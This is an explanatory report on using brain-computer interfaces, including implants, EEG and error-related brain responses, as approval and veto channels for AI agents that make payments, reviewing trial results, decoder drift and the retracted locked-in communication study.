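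Like a person with a cheek switch, the man used his clicks to choose from options the screen highlighted in turn. He first used the speller with a threshold of seven out of seven votes, and later with a threshold of four.

| | Seven votes of seven | Four votes of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts detected | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| False clicks per hour | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| Time from movement to click on screen | 0.93 s | 0.68 s |
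| Correct characters per minute | 9.1 | 10.2 |

The gains in speed were statistically significant, but the differences in detection and false clicks were not. The man had asked for the more sensitive setting and accepted the risk of extra false clicks. If false clicks are spread evenly over time, a payment gate that accepts clicks for ten seconds has a 0.5% chance of receiving a false click at the strict setting and a 1.7% chance at the sensitive one. These rates come from sessions in which he was spelling, so they don't show what would happen during a meal.

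His remaining hand movement also helped the researchers, because they could see on video when each attempt began. In a fully paralysed person, they would have to infer this from the brain signals alone.

### What the implant trials have achieved

BrainGate, an academic research programme, has produced some of the strongest results with needle electrodes. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a BrainGate participant with ALS who has 256 electrodes in the brain area that controls speech. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute.

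Speech at that rate is not limited to one bit, so the user can amend a proposal as well as accept or refuse it. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got over 99% of words right, but it was less accurate in daily life. At home, he rated 53% of sentences as completely correct without editing, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly correct and the rest as wrong. One wrong word may name the wrong account, so an agent should show the user how it interpreted a spoken instruction before acting on it.

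The same man could move a cursor by imagining hand movements and also had an eye tracker, allowing a rare comparison of the two methods in one person. On a grid of 196 small squares, he achieved 2.9 bits per second with the brain-controlled cursor and 0.8 with his gaze. With 36 larger squares, he did better with his gaze, at 2.6 bits per second compared with 1.7 for the cursor. Yes and no buttons can be larger still, so a simple eye tracker may well work better than a brain implant for someone with good eye control. The man used his gaze to switch cursor control on and off.

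The company Synchron mounts its electrodes on a stent, a small mesh tube, and inserts it through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull. Synchron says its first two trials included ten people in total. Participants click by attempting to move a foot. According to Candrea and colleagues, users who pointed with their eyes and clicked with the implant typed 14 to 18 correct characters a minute. Without eye tracking, the implant selected one of five targets with 97.4% accuracy in 2.5 seconds, but with only about 82% accuracy in 0.9 seconds. A payment gate can use the slower setting.

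Neuralink threads flexible electrodes into the cortex and has published its results mostly through its own announcements. The company said in September 2025 that 12 people had received its implant, and it has claimed a cursor rate of 8 bits per second for its first user. These figures don't include the rate of accidental clicks, which matters most at an approval gate.

In March 2026, China's regulator cleared a brain implant, Neuracle's Neural Electronic Opportunity, for clinical use. Alexander and Chu (2026), in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, describe it as the first invasive BCI system in the world to receive such clearance. The device rests on the membrane around the brain. People in its early trials attempted a grasp to close a robotic glove, which is effectively a click, but clearance for medical use does not establish that such a click is reliable enough to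 authorise a payment.

### Braking a car

Speed matters more for an interrupt than for a payment gate. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human*, Zou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a man paralysed in all four limbs could respond through needle electrodes implanted in two brain areas. When a target appeared on a screen, he attempted to click with his right index finger, and the system registered the click after 137 milliseconds on average. Twenty people using a computer mouse were slower as a group. In a driving simulator, he took an average of 290 milliseconds to brake for obstacles.

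The implant has a speed advantage because it picks up the command before a muscle would have moved. But some of the speed may come from anticipation. The researchers counted any click from 50 milliseconds onwards as a valid reaction, and hardly anyone can see a target and respond that fast. The system's specificity, meaning correct inactions as a share of correct inactions plus false clicks, was only 73% in the simple task but above 90% in the braking task.

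The man, who was in California, then drove a real Ford in Michigan. He steered and changed speed by imagining that he was moving his right thumb, while a safety driver sat in the car and software limited it to 4 miles an hour. He scored 0.94 out of 1 on an obstacle course, where each collision multiplied the score by 0.8 and each lane deviation or missed stop sign multiplied it by 0.9. The delay between his command and the movement he saw on video averaged 0.75 seconds on the obstacle course and 1.33 seconds in a mock town. At top speed the car travels 1.3 metres during the shorter delay and 2.4 metres during the longer one, so delays in the network and machinery matter more than his quick reactions.

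He used the click as a brake only in a simulated town, not in the real car. His average score in the simulation was 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the 20 able-bodied drivers, but he completed ten runs, while they each completed two using an unfamiliar joystick. The experiment shows that one trained person can stop a simulated vehicle by brain signal about as well as others can by hand, but not how often the brake would come on by itself during an hour of quiet driving.

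### Thinking a word without meaning to send it

Attempted speech tires people with weak muscles, so some would rather just think the words. But if an approval gate reads this inner speech, a thought that isn't meant as an answer could trigger it. While the woman considers the invoice, she may think "yes, he did come on Tuesday" without wanting to approve anything.

Kunz and colleagues recorded brain signals from four people with needle electrodes in the areas that control movement. In the regions most responsive to speech, a word produced a similar pattern whether the person tried to say it, thought it, heard it or read it silently. The pattern was generally weaker when they did not try to speak. Three participants used a system that decoded whole imagined sentences as they thought them. It got 14% to 33% of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. For the two who tried a 125,000-word vocabulary,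 it got 26% to 54% wrong.

The decoder also picked up some thoughts that participants had not been asked to put into words. When two of them counted coloured shapes in a grid, it produced numbers that tended to rise during the count. But when participants thought freely, the output was mostly gibberish. The immediate risk for a payment agent is therefore a single stray word, because a yes-or-no decoder is designed to detect single words.

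The researchers found a difference between trying to speak and only thinking. They averaged the brain activity for seven words that participants attempted to say, did the same for the words they only thought, and subtracted one average from the other:

motor-intent direction = (average for attempted speech − average for inner speech) / length of that difference

A new recording's position along this direction indicates whether the person is trying to speak. The difference was present even in a man with ALS who could move only his eyes. The team then trained decoders on attempted sentences labelled with their sounds and on inner sentences labelled as silence. In tests on recordings, these decoders largely ignored inner speech and still read attempted speech as well as before, but nobody has yet confirmed this in live use.

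For people who prefer inner speech, Kunz and colleagues tested a keyword that unlocks the system. The system gave no output unless it detected the imagined phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which few people think by accident. One woman with ALS imagined 40 sentences with the keyword and the same 40 without it. The system correctly unlocked or stayed locked in 79 of the 80 trials.

The keyword marks a thought as deliberate, as a raised eyebrow does for a nod, but the evidence for it is still limited. Even if none of the 40 trials without the keyword had unlocked the system, the true rate of false unlocking could be as high as about 7% per sentence. The software also assumed that half of the sentences would begin with the keyword. In daily life the share would be tiny, so a designer should set the assumed share lower and then measure false unlocking over days of ordinary thinking. A payment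 agent could also lock the decoder again after each answer, so that each proposal needs its own keyword.

### Why decoders stop working

A decoder learns from recordings made on particular days, but the signals change over time, which is called **drift**. An EEG cap sits in a slightly different place each time it is worn. Implanted needles shift slightly, their materials age, and the neurons around them begin to behave differently.

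In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues measured drift across 73 sessions over five years with one BrainGate participant, who moved a cursor by attempting to move his hand. One of the two kinds of drift they distinguish is a baseline shift, in which an electrode's average activity rises or falls and pushes the cursor steadily in one direction. Within a session, this false push was about a quarter as strong as the user's full effort. After one to two weeks, it typically reached 79% of full effort, which made control almost impossible. Software can correct a baseline shift by continually updating the averages.

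The other kind is harder to correct. An electrode that was most active when the man aimed right may later be most active when he aims up, so the decoder has to learn a new relation between signal and intention. The usual solution is supervised recalibration, in which the user aims at targets chosen by the system and the software retrains on the known answers. The user can't do anything else with the device in the meantime. An improved decoder cut the time Card and colleagues' participant spent recalibrating his cursor from 17 minutes a day to about nine.

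Wilson and colleagues avoid interrupting the user for recalibration by inferring what she wanted to select. If the cursor moves towards the top left corner and stops there, she probably meant the button in that corner. Their software retrains the decoder as if the inferred targets were correct, giving more weight to the more certain ones. The participant kept control for a month without supervised recalibration.

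Such a method has much less information to use in a yes-or-no channel, because a click has no path that would reveal a mistake. If an accidental yes goes uncorrected, the software may treat it as genuine and retrain on it. Card and colleagues' speech decoder trained at home on sentences that the user had confirmed as correct. A payment agent could likewise learn only from answers that the woman has confirmed in a second step.

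Retraining can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. When Candrea and colleagues simulated regular updates with data from earlier spelling sessions, the share of attempts detected rose from 97.3% to 99.1%, but false clicks rose from 9 to 38 an hour. The updated decoder would be the worse choice for an approval gate, which a designer who checked only the detection rate would miss.

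Surface electrodes tend to drift less. The man in that study used the same decoder until 111 days after his last training session. A week later, it suddenly began missing many of his attempts. The researchers found no fault in the equipment and no change in his health. About four months later, 15 minutes of new training data restored the performance. If he had been relying on a veto window, payments he wanted to stop would have gone out from the first day of the failure. The system therefore needs a routine check that does not depend on someone noticing a problem.

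### Answers from people who cannot move at all

In the **completely locked-in state**, a person can't move even her eyes at will, so nobody can check the decoder against a look or a blink. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024) point out in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* that the paralysis also prevents clinicians from detecting whether the person is conscious.

*Brain-Computer Interface-Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) claimed successful communication with such people. The study used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the skull to measure changes in blood oxygen. Four people with advanced ALS, two permanently in the completely locked-in state and two entering it, supposedly learned to answer yes-or-no questions, including personal questions with known answers.

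Spüler (2019), in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, reanalysed the published data and found no difference between yes and no. The original analysis had averaged over trials and sessions and treated the 20 measuring channels as separate pieces of evidence. Neighbouring channels record nearly the same signal, so this overstated the amount of evidence. When Spüler shuffled the yes and no labels at random, which destroys any real difference, the original method still found a significant one in all ten shuffles. His own classifier was right 49.4% of the time and did not beat chance on any of 42 days. He lacked some of the original data and settings, so he could not repeat the classification exactly, but the shuffling test still shows the statistical error.

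The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, investigated this paper and a 2019 follow-up. DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* reports three cases of misrepresentation. A University of Tübingen commission raised concerns including selective use of data and missing data, according to Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer*, and recommended that the journal retract the 2017 paper. The journal published the *Retraction* (2019) that December. Niels Birbaumer, the senior author, told reporters he stood by the studies, according to Scientific American. In 2022 he and the DFG reached a settlement that left the DFG's decision largely intact.

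A team that again included Chaudhary and Birbaumer tested a different method in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022). The patient, a man with ALS, had needle electrodes in his motor cortex. He heard a tone whose pitch followed the firing of his neurons, and learned to raise or lower it. A computer then read out groups of letters, followed by single letters, and he answered with a high tone for yes or a low tone for no. He spelled about one character a minute. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* explains that he had to select each letter or group twice, the second time to confirm it.

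*Completely locked in man uses brain computer interface to communicate*, a statement by the Wyss Center, which took part in the study, concludes that communication is possible in this state. Spelled text is better evidence than a series of yes-or-no answers because chance almost never produces a sensible sentence. Picking from 26 letters at random would produce a given ten-letter phrase about once in 141 trillion attempts. The evidence is weaker if someone selects the readable passages from a larger amount of nonsense. The study also has only one participant. Given the history, a replication by an unconnected team would add more than further results from the same group.

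### What would show that a decoded yes is an answer

The obvious test is to ask questions whose answers are known, half of them yes and half no. The researchers have to finalise the decoder beforehand, keep the right answers from whoever operates it, and report every session. They also need enough questions, because coin flips would get at least eight out of ten right 5.5% of the time, but at least 15 out of 20 only 2.1% of the time. Spüler criticises a different claim of communication with completely locked-in people, which used EEG, for relying on ten trials.

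Tests with few questions can overstate accuracy, even in healthy users. In *Brain-Based Binary Communication Using Spatiotemporal Features of fNIRS Responses*, 18 healthy people answered six questions by imagining drawing for yes and walking through a place for no. The average accuracy was 67%, but half of them got at least five of the six answers right (83%) on one of two blood-oxygen measures. Guessing would produce that score 11% of the time on a single measure, and more often if the researcher could pick the better of the two. Repetition improves accuracy when the signal is weak. *It takes two (seconds)* tested ten healthy adults and found 68% accuracy for single attempts and 86% when the decoder combined ten attempts into one answer.

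A decoder can score above chance even when the person is not answering on purpose. If someone says "Your name is Maria" to a woman called Anna, her brain may react to the falsehood although she is not trying to answer. A decoder could learn to detect that reaction and pass a test with known answers. To rule this out, researchers can swap the mental tasks, so that the imagined hand movement now means no, or ask the person to give wrong answers on purpose for a while. Deliberate answers will change to match the new instruction, but an involuntary reaction will still depend on whether the statement is true.

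The best way to check a decoded answer is with a second channel, where one exists. In *Single-session communication with a locked-in patient by functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, a man in intensive care answered three questions by imagining a movement, at five and a half minutes per question, and his eye movements confirmed the answers. People with a progressive disease could test their decoder the same way while they can still move their eyes, to learn how well it works before it becomes their only channel.

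Because of drift, a test passed last month is little evidence that the channel works this morning. Before the woman's agent accepts a brain signal as permission to pay, it could ask her several questions with known answers, such as whether her name is Anna, and ask more during the day. Twenty questions at ten seconds each take over three minutes, which is a long time to spend on a bus ticket but reasonable for a day's payments. If her answers are no better than chance, the agent should hold every payment and call someone, since it can't tell whether the electrodes have moved, the decoder has drifted or she is too tired to answer.

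## Brain responses to errors as a veto

An **error-related potential** (ErrP) is the brain's automatic response to noticing an error. It takes no deliberate effort, unlike counting flashes or attempting a grasp, which a person has to repeat for every answer. If the woman in the plumber example expects to pay 480 euros and sees 4,800 on the screen, the response may appear within half a second, and a decoder that recognised it could stop the payment.

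### The signal and how a decoder finds it

The response is strongest over the middle of the head. The voltage dips briefly, rises briefly and then dips again for longer. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials in participants with a spinal cord injury* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements from 16 people who guided a robot arm by moving one hand on a table. In three out of ten trials, the arm stopped and lifted five centimetres without warning. Among the eight able-bodied participants, the average signal reached −5.5 microvolts 0.18 seconds after the fault and 5.8 microvolts at 0.33 seconds. The eight participants with spinal cord injuries had peaks at similar times but smaller ones, at −2.4 and 3.8 microvolts.

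Averaging over many errors removes most of the unrelated brain activity, but a veto has to work the first time. A speller can flash the word "yes" 16 times, but a wrong amount shown to the woman 16 times is unlikely to surprise her each time. The decoder therefore has to recognise the response in one short stretch of EEG, which researchers call single-trial decoding. Usually it starts from a known event, such as the amount appearing on the screen. It compares the next second or so of EEG with earlier examples of errors and correct actions, and computes a score. If the score passes a threshold, the decoder reports an error.

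Researchers have to stage errors to collect those examples, because the woman can't be surprised on request the way she can attempt a grasp. Her agent would have to show her some wrong proposals on purpose, and she may react less to a mistake she knows is an exercise than to one that could cost her money.

*Errare machinale est*, a review of brain responses to errors, describes two ways to use them. The system can cancel or reverse the action that caused the response, or it can recalibrate itself to make the same error less likely. Only cancelling or reversing the action is a veto.

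### A robot with two targets

The best-known test of an ErrP veto comes from *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017), a study from MIT and Boston University. A Baxter industrial robot reached for one of two objects while a person watched from half a metre away. A light showed the person which object was correct. The robot chose at random, with a 70% chance of being right. It first moved its arm sideways, which revealed its choice. If the decoder detected an error response, the robot switched to the other object before reaching forward.

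The timing had to be exact, so a switch under the robot's arm triggered the EEG system when the arm left the table. The cap had 48 electrodes, but after filtering the signal, the decoder used only the nine over the centre of the head, partly to avoid interference from blinks and muscles. It collected 800 milliseconds of EEG and took another 10 to 30 milliseconds to classify it. The output was a single bit, either "keep going" or "switch", which was enough because there were only two targets.

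Twelve people with no training in the task took part. Seven only watched the robot, and the researchers designed the decoder using their recordings. The other five controlled the robot through their EEG, but the researchers excluded one from the analysis because he or she had been meditating. They trained the decoder on each person's first 50 trials, which took about nine minutes, and retrained it after each later block of 50. At a 30% error rate, the first 50 trials would include about 15 errors, which is very few for a decoder that uses 199 measurements per trial.

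The paper reports live performance as an AUC rather than a percentage accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the decoder gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong move than to a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. When the researchers later reanalysed the recordings with all of a person's data available for training, the AUC was 0.65, and they write that live performance was lower.

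That reanalysis counts a trial as correct if the robot ends at the right target. By this measure, the decoder was right in 64% of trials, compared with 56% when the researchers shuffled the labels, so it had picked up some real information. But the robot would have reached the right target in 70% of trials if nobody had corrected it. Following the decoder would therefore have been worse than ignoring the person, because it caused about six more wrong switches than right ones per 100 trials.

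The choice of threshold may explain part of this. The team chose it to minimise

cost = √[0.7 × (1 − hit rate)² + 0.3 × (false-alarm rate)²]

The formula gives more weight to missed errors because a robot's mistake can injure someone. It doesn't take into account that right moves outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one, so even a moderate false-alarm rate produced many wrong switches.

A second error response was more promising. When the decoder's mistake sent the robot to the wrong object, the participants' brains reacted again, with a signal about twice as large and more similar from person to person. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues attribute this to engagement, since the participants knew that the robot was supposed to follow their feedback. In the later analysis, a decoder for this second response was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% by chance. When the robot had started towards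 the right object, accuracy reached 87%. If the robot had also acted on the second response, it could have ended at the right object about 74% of the time, slightly more often than with no correction, but the researchers did not test this live.

A payment agent could use the second response in the same way, by announcing "I am holding the payment" and watching the woman's brain signals for a reaction. If she reacts, the agent should ask her whether to release the money, because releasing it on the reaction alone would treat an involuntary signal as permission.

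### Adding a gesture

With three or more possible targets, an error signal shows that the current choice is wrong but not which one is right. MIT CSAIL's *Brain-Controlled Robots* describes a 2020 successor that added muscle signals for this kind of task. Skin electrodes continuously detected left and right hand gestures, while the EEG decoder checked for an error response at a known moment. The system combined the two signals to detect and correct the robot's mistakes. Seven untrained people used it to supervise a robot that chose its targets on its own.

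The combination sensibly uses the brain's automatic response to interrupt the robot and a deliberate gesture to tell it what to do next. Someone who can't move her hands could replace the gestures with two facial movements. The ErrP is attractive because it avoids deliberate effort. The facial movements would bring that effort back, but only after an error or a false alarm.

### Reversing an unwanted lane change

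Electrodes inside the skull pick up a clearer signal. In *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, Paul Weger and colleagues studied ten people who had electrodes in their brains to monitor their drug-resistant epilepsy. The participants changed lanes in a simple racing game by grasping with a hand, which a decoder detected from their brain activity. When the car changed lanes against their intention, high-frequency activity appeared in the anterior insula, a region folded deep inside each side of the brain, and spread to the prefrontal cortex.

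*Nature Communications* published the accepted manuscript in November 2026. According to BCI, Decoded, an analysis of the recordings reached its highest accuracy, 93%, in the anterior insula. That analysis used half-second windows centred on the time shown, so a result plotted at 0.3 seconds would depend on data up to 0.55 seconds. The analysis shows how much information the region carries, but a live system would have to wait longer than the plotted time to use that information.

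Two of the ten people played with live correction. A decoder trained for each of them checked the first second of brain activity after a lane change and returned the car to its original lane if it detected an error. The researchers set the threshold high to limit false alarms. The decoders caught about 75% of unwanted lane changes and flagged about 5% of intended ones, the same rates as in the earlier worked examples. Correction improved the two players' combined results, but one player benefited more than the other.

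Obstacles in the game left players roughly three to four seconds to react, and the software blocked further lane changes for three seconds after each lane change. A correction that came more than a second late could still save the car, but it could not reverse an instant bank transfer. A payment agent would therefore have to show the proposed transfer and wait for the user's brain response before sending any money.

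The detector also covered only one kind of mistake. Weger and colleagues left out cases in which the player grasped and the car did nothing, because they couldn't tell when the player would have noticed. In the payment example, such a detector might catch a transfer to the wrong person but would miss a bill that the agent forgot to pay. All the players could use their hands, so the study doesn't show how well the correction works for people with paralysis.

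*Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues, 2018) reports better rates in two participants in the BrainGate2 trial, who had needle electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the hand and used them to select targets and type with a cursor. From the recordings, the researchers could detect 70% to 85% of wrong selections while misclassifying at most 3% of correct ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 proposals were wrong, the detector would catch 70 to 85 of them and could raise up to 297 false alarms. The researchers did the analysis afterwards, so the participants did not use the detector to undo selections.

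### Errors in decoded speech and cursor movements

Error detection is particularly useful for people who speak through an implant, since they see the decoder's mistakes as words on a screen. In *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex*, Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues (2025) found that neurons in the area that controls speech change their firing when the displayed word is wrong. The system could detect its own errors from this activity with up to 86% accuracy. Wrong words that sounded like the intended one also produced a different pattern from wrong words with a different meaning.

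This could protect the woman if she gave her instructions through such an implant. If she tried to say "fifteen euros" and the screen showed "fifty euros", her error response could make the agent ask about that word before acting. Even with the best reported accuracy, the agent would ask many needless questions if the decoder were already good. If 5% of words were wrong and the detector were right 86% of the time for both wrong and correct words, it would catch 43 of the 50 errors in 1,000 words but also flag 133 correct words. Checking only the words that matter most, such as names and amounts, would be more useful.

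A related signal appears before a visible error. Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, studied four people with spinal cord injuries in the neck who controlled a cursor through implanted needle electrodes. The researchers counted any cursor movement away from the target as an error. Brain activity differed up to 80 milliseconds before such a movement began. In live use, the software cut the cursor's speed to 30% of the decoded value whenever it detected an error, which improved control. The researchers slowed the cursor instead of stopping it so that the user could still see the effect of her commands and adjust them.

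They also checked whether the classifier was detecting the cursor's direction instead of errors, because the cursor tended to drift in one direction on a given day. The classifier recognised errors and correct movements in every direction, and it did not perform better when the errors were more concentrated in one direction.

The early signal may mean that the user sensed the cursor going off course, or it may be part of the faulty brain activity that moved the cursor the wrong way. Both explanations require the user to be controlling the movement herself. When an AI agent fills in a bank transfer, her brain does not help produce the mistake, so there is no reason to expect a signal before she sees it.

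### When the moment of the error is unknown

Most of these decoders start from an event with a known time, such as the robot's arm leaving the table. Someone reading an invoice may notice a wrong amount as soon as it appears, or ten seconds later when she remembers the quote, so the decoder has to check the EEG continuously.

Lopes-Dias and colleagues tested this live. Their decoder examined a 0.45-second window of EEG every 18 milliseconds and reported an error when two successive windows passed the threshold. The researchers had trained it on 15 other people, so new users could start without first sitting through a long series of staged errors. They adjusted only the threshold for each person, during the first three of eight blocks, and took the results from the last five.

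| | Participants with spinal cord injury | Able-bodied participants |
|---|---|---|
| Error trials with a detection after the error and none before it | 47% | 56% |
| Correct trials with no detection | 72% | 78% |
| Participants whose hit rate was above chance | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Four of the eight people with spinal cord injuries showed no clear error response, and the same four had hit rates that did not exceed chance. Lopes-Dias and colleagues doubt that the injury itself was the cause, because the other four had signals much like those of able-bodied people. They suggest that depression, anxiety or medication might play a role and recommend assessing these in future studies. The woman in the example should therefore be tested for a usable signal before anyone builds a veto on it. Training a decoder on her own EEG might not help, since the researchers found that a personal decoder would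 have made no difference for three of the five participants at chance level.

The false alarms are a bigger obstacle. Correct trials in the group with injuries lasted 2.1 seconds on average, and at least 28 in 100 contained a false detection, which amounts to eight or more a minute. The robot ignored these detections to keep the experiment running smoothly, so the participants never felt the effect, but a real interrupt would have stopped the arm every few seconds.

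Kim, Maurus and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction*, report a much higher figure of 91%. Nine people watched a simulated robot on the Moon announce which of three tools it would point to. In a third of cases, it then pointed to the wrong one. A decoder trained on each person checked a new window of brain signals every 50 milliseconds. The 91% is balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of correct cases left unflagged. Individual results ranged from 80% to 97%.

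The two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues scored the decoder only during a two-second period in which the robot's arm position made its choice clear. They also scored each window separately, whereas Lopes-Dias and colleagues counted a whole trial as a failure after one false detection. A decoder that checked 20 windows a second and wrongly flagged 9% of them in correct cases would flag almost two a second, though many would come in bursts. The 91% therefore does not show that someone could wear the system all day.

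A payment agent can avoid much of the problem by creating events at known times. It could show the payee, the amount and the account one at a time, and run the decoder for a second after each. This would work best for errors she can recognise at a glance. If she has to work out whether the plumber charged for the same part twice, her reaction could come at any time. Reading also involves eye movements, which contaminate EEG. Lopes-Dias and colleagues asked their participants to keep looking at the target for this reason, and the people in the MIT experiment looked at a fixed point at the start of each trial.

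### Wrong goal or wrong method

A plain error signal doesn't show what went wrong. KAIST, a South Korean research university, announced in September 2026 that it and Microsoft Research Asia had distinguished two kinds of error. The method, Neural Value Alignment, relies on prediction errors, which are brain responses to a difference between what a person expected and what happened. A reward prediction error appears when an AI system pursues the wrong goal, and a state prediction error appears when it pursues the right goal in an unexpected way.

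The agent would have the wrong goal if it prepared to pay an invoice that the woman wanted to dispute. If she wanted to pay it but the agent chose her savings account, only the method would be wrong. KAIST's algorithm would make the agent reconsider what she wants in the first case and look for another way to pay in the second. This would help because a yes-or-no channel can't carry such a correction.

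The researchers recorded EEG while people watched an AI system perform tasks, and found different patterns for the two kinds of error and for both together. They trained a deep-learning decoder to tell the patterns apart. The evidence that an AI system can adapt to these signals comes from simulation, where their method adjusted faster than existing ones when a person's goal suddenly changed or some of the feedback was missing. KAIST's announcement gives no decoding accuracy, so it is unclear how often a real agent would change the goal when it should have changed the method. That mistake could be worse than a simple stop, because the agent would abandon a task that the person wanted done.

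Researchers have also used error responses as a training reward. Kim and colleagues describe earlier work in which a real robot used these responses to learn the meaning of human gestures. It learned through reinforcement learning, which makes actions with good feedback more likely. The user doesn't have to rate each action or define success in advance. Decoder errors also matter less than in a veto, because training can combine many responses. With a 75% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the decoder would flag an unwanted action about 15 times in 20 and a wanted one about once in 20. But training can't average out a consistent bias. If surprising actions cause error responses even when they are good, the robot will learn to do what people expect, which may not be what they want.

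### Is it a faster stop button?

Oklahoma State University's *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (2026) makes the strongest claim for speed. Hemanth Manjunatha, an engineer there, says an operator's brain registers a mistake before the hand can move to correct it. He is developing a framework for people who control robots remotely at places such as nuclear sites. When the framework detects an error response, the robot slows down, stops or hands control back to the operator.

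This is true of the brain's response, but a system also has to record and decode it. A healthy adult waiting for a signal can press a button about a quarter of a second after it appears, which is faster than the error detectors were.

| System | Brain activity the decoder uses | Approximate time from error to decision |
|---|---|---|
| MIT robot | The first 0.8 s after the arm moves | 0.81–0.83 s |
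| Robot arm with unknown error time | 0.45 s windows, trained on activity from 0.3 to 0.75 s after the error | 0.77 s |
| Racing game | The first second after the lane change | Just over 1 s |

A robot arm moving at half a metre a second travels 40 centimetres in 0.8 seconds. The operator of such an arm would do better to keep a finger on a button. Zou and colleagues' participant, who could not use his hands, braked in a simulator in an average of 290 milliseconds using a deliberate signal from his implant.

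For someone with slower channels, an error detector could pause the action early. Holding her gaze on a target can take nearly two seconds, and counting flashes takes five seconds or more. The detector could respond before either, which would give her time to answer in another way. In a ten-second veto window, however, saving a second or two matters less than whether the detector catches the error.

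Manjunatha's framework adds rules in Signal Temporal Logic, a mathematical language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. A rule might require the robot's speed to fall below a limit within 0.3 seconds of an error detection. This rule gives no protection when the decoder misses the error. A rule that always keeps the robot a fixed distance from people would still apply, because it does not depend on the EEG. The framework was under development in March 2026, when the university described simulations and plans to release data and code but no test results.

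Speed also doesn't help if the person fails to notice the error. In *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, 16 people moved a cursor towards a target while the software occasionally rotated its path by different amounts. The decoder's output varied with the size of the rotation, though not in direct proportion, and reflected how large an error had to be for each person to perceive it. A payment of 4,800 euros instead of 480 might cause a clear response, while one wrong digit in a long account number might cause none. People are also more likely to overlook errors that rarely occur.

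People can learn to notice smaller errors. Fierce Biotech's *Study shows promise of brain interface training to aid neuropsychiatric patients* describes five days of training on a similar cursor task. The system measured the error positivity, the part of the response that accompanies conscious awareness of an error, and showed participants its strength. Their perception of small deviations improved, which conventional practice had not achieved. But training on cursor paths would probably do little to help someone spot an unrelated error, such as a forged invoice.

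### Surprise or disapproval

An error response reflects how an outcome compares with what the person expected. Ossandon, Perrone-Bertolotti and colleagues (2020), in *Human Anterior Insula Encodes Performance Feedback and Relays Prediction Error*, describe how the brain monitors performance by comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones, using a network that includes the anterior insula. A veto instead needs to compare what the agent proposes with what the person wants. The two comparisons often give the same result, because people generally expect a helpful agent to do what they want, but the results differ in two of the four cases below.

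| | She wants the payment | She does not want the payment |
|---|---|---|
| She expected it | No response, and the payment goes through | Possibly no response, so the veto fails |
| She did not expect it | A response may block a payment she likes | A response blocks the payment correctly |

Suppose the plumber offers a discount for prompt payment, so the agent proposes paying 430 euros instead of 480. She is surprised and pleased, but a decoder that detects surprise would stop the payment. The opposite mistake can happen when the agent proposes the usual payment for a subscription she has meant to cancel for months. The proposal doesn't surprise her, so her brain may give no error response even though she would refuse if asked. An agent that repeats a mistake could cause the same problem, because she will come to expect the mistake.

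The experiments offer some evidence that the signal reflects more than rarity. In seven of the eight MIT sessions in which people only watched, the robot chose wrongly half the time, so errors were not rare. The researchers still found error responses, and in their later analysis the decoder was about as accurate as in the sessions where the robot was usually right. But a light had shown participants which object was correct, and they had no reason to care which one the robot picked. The decoder could have detected a response to the mismatch between the light and the robot's choice, even if participants didn't disapprove of that choice.

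Other designs also leave it unclear whether the decoder detects errors or surprise. In Lopes-Dias and colleagues' study, the robot arm stopped and lifted whenever it made an error, a movement that would be surprising even if it helped. Kim and colleagues note that error responses can reflect unusual situations or a person's preferences as well as errors. A better test would include all four cases in the table, including welcome surprises and unwelcome actions that participants expect. If the decoder flagged the welcome surprises and missed the expected unwelcome actions, it would be detecting surprise. Participants should also choose their own goals and have something to lose, since disapproving of a robot's choice in a laboratory may feel different from losing 480 euros.

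Until someone runs such a test, an agent has good reason to ask a question when it detects an error response. If the response comes after the amount appears, the agent can hold the payment and ask, "Is 430 euros right?" The woman can then answer with a deliberate signal. At 20 proposals a day and a 5% false-alarm rate, she would answer about one unnecessary question a day. The agent should never release a payment that needs her approval just because she showed no error response, since that could mean she agrees, missed the error or expected it.

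## When an AI helps to read the answer

Most of the decoders described so far use only the sensor recording, but an AI assistant can also consider the situation. Suppose the woman in the plumber example has an invoice on her screen that is due today, and her EEG gives weak evidence of a yes. The assistant can combine the two and conclude that she probably wants to pay. This can make a weak channel appear much more capable, but part of the answer then comes from the assistant.

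### How context strengthens a weak signal

An assistant can use context to infer what the person is trying to do. If she steers a robot arm towards a table with a cup on the left and a spoon on the right, and the arm drifts left, she probably wants the cup. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* that probabilistic methods keep a probability for each possible goal and update it with every observation. These methods are easy to interpret but depend heavily on accurate assumptions about what the user is likely to want. Deep-learning methods can be very accurate with enough training data, but they perform poorly on intentions missing from that data.

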